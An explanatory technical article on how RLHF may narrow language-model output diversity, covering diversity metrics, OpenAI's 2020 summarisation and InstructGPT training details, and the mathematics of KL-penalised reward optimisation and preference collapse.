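# How Human-Feedback Training for Summarisation and Instruction Following May Narrow Language-Model Outputs

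## What is a model's output distribution, and how is narrowing measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. OpenAI used it in 2020 to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions. The same approach produced ChatGPT and Claude. People often complain that such models give much the same answer every time. Whether the complaint is fair depends a good deal on what counts as the same answer.

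Training starts from a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raises the probability of example responses written by people or by other models. A separate network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons of responses to score any single response. In the RLHF step, an algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original SFT model.

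SFT and RLHF both change the model's output distribution, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible response to a prompt. Narrowing is a change in the shape of that distribution.

### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens and to the end marker. Suppose a model summarises a post about a rental dispute as "Landlord kept deposit". If the three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, each given the words before it, and the end marker has a probability of 0.9 after them, the summary has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 5.4%.

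In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) picture a model's output distribution as a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a finished response. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^44 different ten-token responses, which is too many to list, so researchers sample responses and infer the distribution's shape from them.

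A setting called temperature affects how varied a model's samples are. At temperature 1, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. At any other temperature T above 0, it first raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, at temperature 0.5, three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% change to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the model gives one fixed response per prompt. Responses at temperature 0 therefore reveal almost nothing about variety, because a model that gives one of many options a slightly higher probability than the rest looks the same as a model with only one option.

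*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives an example in which a small model completes a story about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At temperature 0.25, four of the five sampled endings were "It was a fire." At 0.8, the fire crew arrived in one ending. At 1.1, the endings varied more, but one read "It turned out to be a mechanic." Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, which makes nonsense more likely as well as good alternatives.

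Studies of RLHF sample model outputs in different ways. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled at temperature 1. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at temperature 0.6 and, at each step, only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Both choices are defensible, and the second is closer to how people run these models, but the two studies' diversity scores are not comparable.

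### Entropy and mode collapse

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The sum runs over all outcomes, and p is the probability of each. Suppose a model can give only four summaries of a post.

Suppose a model can produce four summaries of an article. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is log 4, or 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Taking the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of outcomes, which is easier to interpret. The even distribution has 4 effective summaries and the lopsided one has 1.18, although both can produce all four. Sixteen draws from the even distribution have a 96% chance of including all four summaries, while sixteen draws from the lopsided one have a 61% chance of all being the same summary.

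Extreme narrowing is called mode collapse. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that often produced only a few of the kinds of picture, or "modes", in its training data. For language models, it means that the output distribution is strongly concentrated on one or a few kinds of response. There is no agreed threshold, but the 97% summariser has clearly collapsed, while a fall from four effective summaries to three is narrowing but hardly collapse. Narrowing can also happen without any mode disappearing. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) found image generators that covered every category in a dataset but were still less diverse than the dataset itself.

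One can compute the entropy of a real model's output distribution if its probabilities are open to inspection. Cheng and colleagues show that this entropy equals the sum of the next-token entropies along a response, averaged over responses. However, entropy over strings does not distinguish a swapped synonym from a different reading of the post. Suppose that at every token the model faces a choice of about 98% against 2%, which has an entropy of roughly 0.1. Over 100 tokens the total is 10, and the exponential of 10 gives about 22,000 effective responses, most of which could be rewordings of one another. Most measures of text diversity are meant to avoid this problem by comparing sampled responses for similarity.

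### One prompt or many

Such a comparison can measure diversity per input or across inputs, depending on how the responses are collected. Per-input diversity is how much repeated responses to one prompt differ, while across-input diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. To measure per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. To measure across-input diversity, they pooled the first response to each prompt and scored the pool once.

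A model can lose per-input diversity and keep across-input diversity. If a summariser has settled on one accurate summary for each post, sixteen summaries of the rental dispute will be identical, so per-input diversity is zero. Across-input diversity stays high because that summary is nothing like the summary of a post about a wedding. A model can also keep per-input diversity and lose across-input diversity. If a broken model picked at random from fifty stock lines, whatever the post, sixteen draws for one post would look varied, but the pool of 500 would contain at most fifty different lines.

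Low per-input diversity would bother someone who wants ten ideas for a story title, while low across-input diversity would bother someone reading thousands of machine-written reviews, each from a different prompt.

### Four common measures

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The simplest diversity score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the total number. This penalises long text, because the more one writes, the more one repeats common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

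EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of different tokens in C random draws if every token is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 1,000, a hundred such draws give about 95 different tokens and a thousand draws give about 632. The simple ratio N/C falls from 0.95 to 0.63 although the source has not changed, whereas EAD is 1 in both cases.

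The correction is only approximate because real words are far from equally likely. Liu and colleagues report that EAD still fell with length on Twitter data. However, it agreed better than the simple ratio with crowdworkers' diversity ratings. Across ten dialogue systems on one dataset, EAD's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.62, against 0.42 for the simple ratio. On a second dataset the gain was small, 0.65 against 0.62.

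The bigger limitation is that EAD measures only variety in wording. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to answer the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" in several ways. One set of answers ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really". Another said five times, in different words, that not much had happened. N-gram scores barely distinguish the two sets. On dialogue sets like these, the simple distinct score correlated at 0.34 with whether the writer had been asked for varied content, compared with 0.63 for human raters.

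**Sentence-embedding distance** uses a neural network to convert each response into a vector, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. On the same dialogue test, a measure of this type reached 0.59, close to the human raters.

The average distance between pairs of responses has become the usual measure of diversity in meaning, but one problem is that it rises more and more slowly as variety grows. If a large sample contains m equally common and wholly unrelated kinds of response, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.95 for twenty. Going from four kinds to twenty therefore raises the score by only about a quarter.

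The result also depends on which network does the embedding. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how unrelated the topics were. Average pairwise distance often ranked the sets wrongly, and its strengths changed from one embedding network to another. They recommend against using it. Their sets held 10,000 sentences each, which is very different from 16 responses to one prompt, so their conclusion may not fully apply here, but it is still a reason not to rely on this score alone.

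**Entailment-based diversity.** "She should leave him" and "She should not leave him" contradict each other, but an embedding network may well place them close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) instead measures diversity with a classifier that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add 0. A set with two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment scores 2 − 1 = 1. A version that weights each label by the classifier's confidence reached 0.62 on the dialogue test, although the difference from the embedding measure was within the margin of error.

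These classifiers learn from single sentences, so using them on longer responses takes a workaround. Kirk and colleagues compared sentences sampled from the responses, while Karouzos and colleagues compared sentences in the same position in each response. The classifiers are also awkward to use on summaries, because two accurate summaries of the same post should not contradict each other. If a summariser scores high on contradictions, some of its summaries are probably wrong.

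Friedman and Dieng's **Vendi score** adapts a measure from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives an effective number of species. Their method puts the similarity of every pair of responses into a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of responses, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. A sample made up of two unrelated responses, each repeated equally often, scores 2. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. Twenty unrelated, equally common kinds of response score 20 if the sample is large enough to contain them, but a sample of 16 responses cannot score above 16.

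The Vendi score is much easier to interpret than an average distance, but it is only as good as the similarities used to compute it. Karouzos and colleagues compute both measures from the same embeddings. They point out that agreement between the two is therefore expected and is not independent confirmation, so four scores that include both may amount to only three pieces of evidence.

### How length distorts the scores

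Fine-tuning tends to change the length of a model's responses, often making them longer, and length affects nearly all of these measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows this with news articles, using an n-gram score where higher means more diverse. Full articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. The full articles scored lower because longer texts have more room for repetition, not because the writing was less original.

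Response length also affects embedding-based measures. Cheng and colleagues note that a long response has to fit into a vector of the same size as a short one, often by averaging over its tokens, which can hide differences. Total entropy instead tends to increase with length, because it adds up over tokens. A model with half as much uncertainty per token but responses four times as long has twice the total entropy.

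A crude way to control for length is to cut all responses to the length of the shortest before scoring them. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) uses a more careful method, ranking each response only against others with the same word count, using a reference collection of 800,000 stories. A claim that one model is less diverse than another should at least include the lengths of both models' responses.

### Losing bad responses and losing good ones

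A diversity score, even a perfect one, does not measure quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. Suppose that before training, ten of a model's sixteen summaries misstate the post in ten different ways, and the other six are accurate and emphasise three different points. After training, all sixteen are accurate and between them emphasise the same three points. Measured diversity has probably dropped, but only the errors have been lost. If all sixteen instead emphasise just one of those points, training has also removed two good options.

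Researchers separate these cases by setting a quality threshold, in one of two ways that can give opposite results. Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity once over all responses and once over only the correct ones. A fall in the second measure shows narrowing among good responses. Shypula and colleagues count how many different acceptable responses a model gives in a fixed number of tries. If one model gives 4 acceptable responses out of 16, all different, and another gives 16 acceptable responses of 8 different kinds, the second is narrower among its good responses, but a user who samples 16 times gets twice as many different good responses from it.

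Either method needs some way of telling good responses from bad. Code can be tested and arithmetic answers can be checked, but a person or model has to judge a summary of a Reddit post, and the judge's taste affects the measurement. Human ratings of diversity are imperfect too. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant found that raters marked varied sets of responses as less diverse when the writing was poor.

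## How were the summarisation models and InstructGPT trained?

OpenAI trained the summarisation models and InstructGPT to give responses that people prefer, and chose many of the training settings based on which version human raters liked best. Neither team made variety a goal, although the summarisation team expected one term in their reward formula to preserve it. Several other settings could have made the outputs more or less varied as a side effect.

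### Summarising Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) criticised supervised fine-tuning because it trains a model to put probability on all the human-written text it learns from, including bad examples, and penalises a made-up fact no more severely than an unlucky choice between synonyms. They wanted a model that concentrated on good summaries, so they intended some narrowing.

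The summarisation data came from TL;DR, a collection of about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a short summary added by the poster ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers kept posts from forums that a general reader could follow. They also limited summaries to 24 to 48 tokens, because length affects how people judge a summary. That left 123,169 posts, and they held out about 5% of these for validation. More than half came from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds were about relationships of some kind. Summaries of such similar posts will be somewhat alike however the model is trained.

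The base models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Both went through one epoch of SFT, or one pass through the data. The only example summary for each post was the one its poster wrote.

Next, paid labellers compared pairs of summaries. Each labeller wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean before seeing the post, then read it and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confidently. The instructions gave the most weight to capturing the essence of the post and the least to matching its style. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons. Somewhat more than two fifths of these included the poster's own summary, and the rest compared one model's output with another's. The released dataset is larger. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation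 Details of RLHF with PPO* and found 92,858 training comparisons in the dataset.

To make the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the SFT model and added an output layer that produces one number. They trained it to minimise this loss:

loss(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is a post, y_w is the summary the labeller preferred, and y_l is the other one. r_θ(x, y) is the score the reward model gives summary y of post x, and θ is the model's parameters. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. E is the average over the comparisons. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other, the scores imply a 73% chance that the labeller would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the implied chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

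The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so after training the researchers shifted all the scores to make the posters' own summaries average 0. Each score depends on just one post and one summary, so a summary gets the same score for a post however many times the summarisation model has already produced it.

In the last step, the team trained the SFT model, now called the policy, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generated summaries for a batch of 256 or 512 posts, and the reward model scored each finished summary. Another network, the value function, estimated the eventual reward from the part generated so far. PPO then made tokens more likely if they led to a better result than this estimate and less likely if they led to a worse one, while limiting how much each update could change the policy. Because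 this step needs no human-written summaries, the team could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, again holding out about 5%. Training ran for a million summaries, an average of three or four per post.

The full reward was:

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives summary y for post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives it. The SFT model stays fixed during this step and serves as the reference model. β (beta) sets the size of the penalty, and was 0.05 in the main runs. Suppose a summary scores 2, and PPO has raised its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The log of the ratio is 6.9, the penalty is 0.35, and the reward is 1.65. A summary that has become less probable earns a small bonus instead. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence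 from the reference model, which is why the term is usually known as the KL penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the KL penalty. It kept the policy's summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen in training, and they expected it to act as an entropy bonus, so that the policy would keep sampling different summaries instead of "collapsing to a single mode". The bonus comes from the π_RL part of the log ratio, since the average of −β log π_RL is β times the policy's entropy. The π_SFT part rewards summaries to which the SFT model assigns high probability. Whether the penalty prevents collapse depends on how large β is relative to the differences in score between summaries.

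In their appendix, three 1.3B runs against the same reward model reached KL divergences of 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving β raised the divergence fivefold. The final policies had divergences of 18.0 for the 1.3B model and 14.0 for the 6.7B model. At a divergence of 14, a typical summary from the policy is about 1.2 million times as probable as it was under the SFT model. That increase builds up over many tokens, and in a 48-token summary each token is only about a third more probable on average. The penalty at this divergence was 0.05 × 14, or 0.7 points. When two summaries' scores differ by that much, the reward model's predicted probability that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring one is about two in three.

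β does not fix the distance, however. Huang and colleagues also used 0.05, and two of their runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached divergences of around 50 and 85.

### What the labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3B RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries about 70% of the time.

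The RLHF summaries were also longer, which gave them more room to cover the post. To control for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from the sources of the two summaries and the log of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that log ratio to zero to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. Preference for the RLHF models fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7B model at about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

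Labellers also rated summaries individually on a scale of 1 to 7. The 6.7B RLHF model got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The biggest gain was in coverage. One post was by a man nervous about cycling to the beach with a new acquaintance on his first ever date. The supervised model's summary mentioned a date at the beach and asked what to bring. The RLHF model's summary also included that it was his first date, that they were cycling, and that he was nervous.

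All the models in these final human evaluations ran at temperature 0, because very low temperatures had given better summaries than moderate ones in an earlier test. The raters therefore judged one fixed summary per model for each post, and their ratings could not reflect how much a model's summaries varied.

### Extending the method to instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, at sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Labellers wrote the rest, including most of those for SFT. The team removed near-duplicates and used at most 200 prompts from any one user.

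These prompts leave much more room for variety than a Reddit summary does. For example, a request for a story about a bear who goes to the beach has many acceptable answers. Of the customer prompts in the reward-model data, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement, 11.2% asked for ideas, and only 4.2% asked for a summary.

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For SFT, they wrote example responses (demonstrations) for about 13,000 prompts, and the models trained on these for 16 epochs. After the first epoch, validation loss rose, so the models were giving less probability to demonstrations they had not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues continued training because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. Narrowing around a few responses would raise validation loss, but other causes could too.

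The published comparisons used these 16-epoch models as the SFT baselines. According to the appendix, PPO started from separate SFT models trained for only two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. These two-epoch models were also the reference for the KL penalty. Comparing InstructGPT with the published SFT baseline therefore mixes the effect of PPO with the effect of much less SFT.

For the reward model, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. The loss is the same as in the summarisation project, averaged over the pairs from each ranking:

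loss(θ) = −[2/(K(K − 1))] E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

In this version, E covers all the pairs from a ranking together, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. The team processed all the pairs from a prompt at once because shuffling them into one dataset had made the reward model overfit within a single epoch. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size because they had found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

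PPO training then used about 31,000 customer prompts and 256,000 responses, or about eight responses per prompt. The team set β to 0.02 and checked this value against human ratings, which were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 or 2.

PPO alone made the models worse at some standard tests, among them reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on the kind of text that GPT-3 had originally learned from. They named this version PPO-ptx, and it is what "InstructGPT" normally refers to. Training maximised:

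E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π_RL(x)]

The first part is the average of the same reward as before, with x now a prompt and y a response from the policy. In the second part, x is a passage from the pretraining data, and π_RL(x) is the probability that the policy assigns to it. γ (gamma) sets the weight of the second part. It was 27.8 here and 0 in the plain PPO version.

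A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining updates. On the 1.3B model, the team raised β as high as 2, a hundred times its normal value, with the pretrained GPT model as the reference. The test scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The pretraining updates train the policy to keep assigning probability to a wide range of ordinary text. That might also preserve some variety in its answers to instructions, but the paper does not test this.

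Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's responses to the 175B GPT-3's in 85% (±3 points) of comparisons, and in 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Labellers even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175B SFT baseline 73% of the time. On tasks such as summarisation, where a response should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Adding the pretraining updates made little difference to labellers' preferences.

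### Choices that could affect variety

| | Summarisation (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sizes | 1.3B and 6.7B | 1.3B, 6B and 175B |
| Writers of the SFT examples | Reddit users | About 40 contractors |
| SFT prompts | 123,169, less about 5% held out | About 13,000 |
| SFT epochs before PPO | 1 | 2, with 10% pretraining data |
| SFT epochs for the baseline | 1 | 16 |
| Human judgements | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings of 4–9 responses to 33,000 prompts |
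| Reward model | Same size as the policy | 6B throughout |
| Responses generated during PPO | 1 million | 256,000 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Pretraining updates during PPO | None | Yes, in PPO-ptx |
| Temperature in human preference tests | 0 | Not stated |

A great many Reddit users wrote the example summaries, each in their own way and with no thought of training a model. InstructGPT's examples were probably more uniform in style, because its contractors worked from the same instructions and asked OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. The contractors also ranked the responses for the reward model. In both projects, SFT used one response per prompt, so the data contained no direct evidence that a prompt can have several good answers.

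How InstructGPT's training handled tied rankings could also matter. The interface encouraged labellers to mark a tie when two responses were about equally good, and the team then dropped tied pairs from the reward model's training data. If two quite different stories about the bear are equally good, the reward model gets no direct evidence that they deserve the same score, and PPO will act on any difference between their scores. Labellers also saw up to nine responses at once but judged only how good each one was, so the rankings did not reward variety itself.

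InstructGPT's β is hard to compare with that of the summarisation models, so its lower value may not mean a weaker restraint. The two reward models' scores may have different spreads. The log ratio also adds up over tokens, so with the same β and the same average log ratio per token, a 400-token answer incurs ten times the penalty of a 40-token summary. Ouyang and colleagues report β but not the KL divergence their final models reached.

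The sampling temperature during PPO could also matter. InstructGPT was trained on responses sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Huang and colleagues, who closely followed the original summarisation settings, sampled at 0.7. This lower temperature makes likely summaries more common and unusual ones rarer, so the unusual ones get fewer chances to earn a high reward.

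### Did either team measure diversity?

Neither team measured how varied its models' outputs were, either for one prompt or across prompts. The papers and their appendices contain a few closely related results.

For the summarisation models, Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of adjacent word pairs in each summary that were copied from the post. This share fell from 48.9% after SFT to 46.0% after RLHF in the 6.7B model, but rose from 49.0% to 53.3% in the 1.3B model. They also computed ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the poster's summary. Neither measure shows how much a model's summaries of the same post vary, since a model could score high or low on either while giving the same summary every time. The KL divergences don't show this either, since a policy can move far from the reference model by switching to different summaries without producing a narrower range of them.

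A more suggestive result is that two labellers agreed 71% of the time when comparing pairs of samples from the 6.7B supervised model, but only 60% of the time for pairs from the RLHF model, both at temperature 0.7. Agreement could have fallen because the RLHF model's summaries had become more alike, or because they were different but equally good. The 60% figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 6 points.

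The clearest loss of across-input diversity is in samples from a policy that the team deliberately over-optimised, to a KL divergence of about 250, more than ten times that of the final models. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend all contain the phrase "negatively effecting", and several end with "pls halp", though they still convey roughly what each post was about.

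Ouyang and colleagues have an appendix section headed "Data diversity", which describes the range of prompts. They did compute entropy, but as part of a test for social bias. The test measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two nearly identical sentences, such as one with "he" and one with "she". A model with no preference scores 1 bit. On Winogender, one of the two test sets, the 175B models averaged 0.735 for GPT-3, 0.503 for the SFT baseline, 0.618 for plain PPO and 0.737 for PPO-ptx. These values correspond to splits of roughly 79–21 for GPT-3 and PPO-ptx and 89–11 for SFT. Across both test sets, three versions of the instructions and three model sizes, the SFT baseline had the lowest entropy in 14 of 18 cases.

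This test is weak evidence that SFT narrows outputs and that PPO-ptx undoes the narrowing. It only measures how a model divides probability between two sentences supplied by the researchers, either of which the model might almost never write. The SFT baseline was also trained for 16 epochs, while the models from which PPO started were trained for two. And when the prompt asked for respectful language, PPO-ptx usually scored well below GPT-3 too.

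Some of the printed samples are consistent with narrowing. Ouyang and colleagues sampled InstructGPT at temperature 1 but GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 did badly at high temperatures. A model that stays coherent at temperature 1 probably assigns less probability to unlikely tokens, though much of the output it has lost may be nonsense. InstructGPT's answers about eating socks after meditating, firing a cannonball at a pumpkin and stealing from a grocery store all open with "There is no". The team had picked those prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, so their selection may partly explain the repetition. They suspected that InstructGPT's hedging came from their instructions to labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

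## Why does optimising against a reward concentrate probability?

PPO trains the policy to increase its average reward, which it can do by shifting probability towards higher-scoring responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. A policy that gives each response a third of the probability earns 0.7 on average. Dropping the worst response and splitting the probability equally between the other two raises the average to 0.95. The highest possible average is 1.0, and the policy can reach it only by putting all the probability on the top response.

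Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives one fixed response to each prompt, unless responses tie for the top score, in which case any split between them is equally good. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a small lead is enough. If 51% of labellers prefer one response to another, an accurate reward model scores the preferred response slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward alone will never produce the other.

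### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes this result, and one can work out exactly how. For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the score of response y, and the sums run over all possible responses. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

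J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives:

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. It gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a constant to every reward does not change π\*, because the rescaling cancels it. At π\*, every response has the same reward after the penalty is subtracted, so moving probability from one response to another does not improve the objective.

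Z cancels out as well when one compares two responses:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

The reward model's training loss treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Dividing the log odds by β raises the odds to the power 1/β, which is the 20th power for the summarisation models' β of 0.05.

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and labellers prefer the first by 51 to 49, the odds are 1.04 to 1. The 20th power of 1.04 is about 2.2, so the optimal policy splits its probability between them about 69/31. A 55/45 preference becomes about 98/2, and a 60/40 preference becomes about 99.97/0.03. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the power is 50, and even the 51/49 preference becomes 88/12.

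In the 60/40 case, two in five labellers prefer the response that the optimal policy gives only once in about 3,300 tries. This happens even though the reward model correctly captures the split in labellers' preferences.

The number of alternatives matters too. Suppose 10,001 responses are equally likely under the reference model, and labellers prefer one of them by 60 to 40 over each of the others, which are all equally good. The optimal policy then makes the preferred response 3,325 times as probable as any other, but the others together still hold 75% of the probability. It may therefore produce many different strings, though these could be rewordings of one another.

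Real training stops short of π\*. In both of OpenAI's projects, the policy sampled only a handful of responses per prompt, far too few to learn the score of each possible response. It therefore has to generalise from one prompt to another, and it mostly learns which features of a response tend to earn reward. The runs by Huang and colleagues also showed that the same β can lead to quite different end points. The formula is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the policy.

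### What the KL penalty protects

The entropy bonus that Stiennon and colleagues expected is one of two terms in the KL penalty:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The second term favours responses that are likely under the reference model, and maximising it alone would put all the probability on the most likely one. With no reward, the sum of the second term and the entropy term is highest exactly when the policy equals the reference model.

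Both terms are weak when β is small. Suppose one response is ten times as probable as another under the reference model. At β = 0.05, this advantage equals 0.05 × log 10, or 0.115 points of reward, which is offset if labellers prefer the rarer response by just 53 to 47. A response that starts out a million times rarer becomes as probable as the other if labellers prefer it by two to one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is that exp(reward/β) is never zero, so every response that is possible under the reference model stays possible under the optimal policy. This is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. The 99.97/0.03 split satisfies the theorem, yet a user who sampled sixteen responses would almost certainly get the same one every time.

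Under the same formula, the distribution can also widen, but with two responses this happens only if the reward mildly favours the rarer one. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the probability and response B 10%, which makes 1.38 effective responses. If labellers prefer B 52.7% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.05 is an even split, or 2 effective responses. If they prefer B 55% of the time, the optimum is 14% A and 86% B, which is still slightly more even than the original. Above about 55.5%, the policy favours B more heavily than the reference model favoured A.

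With more than two responses, optimisation can widen the distribution under less unusual conditions. Suppose a reference model gives the same evasive reply 80% of the time and spreads the other 20% evenly over twenty good answers, so it has about 3 effective responses. If the reward model scores the good answers equally and the evasive reply well below them, the optimal policy drops the evasive reply and has 20 effective responses.

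So whether the objective narrows the distribution depends on the scores. It does when the scores differ between responses that the reference model produces about equally often, or when they are higher for responses that are already common. If reward models tend to score typical text more highly, the second condition would often hold.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues ask what a policy ought to do when labellers disagree, and answer that it should reproduce the disagreement. They call this preference matching, and define it as:

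π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

The sum runs over all responses y′. If labellers split 70/30 between two responses, a preference-matching policy produces them in the same ratio. Xiao and colleagues intend preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, such as a request to suggest a drink.

The optimum of standard RLHF differs from this target in two ways. It divides the reward by β, which exaggerates the majority's lead whenever β is below 1, and it multiplies by the reference model's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues focus on the multiplication because it skews the result even at β = 1. Suppose labellers prefer tea to coffee by 70 to 30, but the reference model gives coffee nine times the probability of tea. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives coffee a probability of 79%. If the reference model's ratio is 99 to 1, the figure is 98%. As the reference model's split approaches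 100/0, so does the policy's, whatever the labellers prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse".

Better human data cannot prevent it, because the example already assumes the reward model captures labellers' preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same broad family, the f-divergences, does not help either, because the result still depends on the reference model's probabilities.

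At the values of β that OpenAI used, however, the exaggeration is usually the larger problem. With β = 0.05, the 70/30 preference for tea becomes odds of about 23 million to one, which far outweigh the reference model's 9-to-1 preference for coffee. The minority who wanted coffee therefore lose out even though the reference model favoured their choice.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for signs of preference collapse in two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. Under the reference model, one response was usually vastly more probable than the other, while the preferences implied by the reward model were much more even. They suspect this is due to length, since each added token lowers a response's probability.

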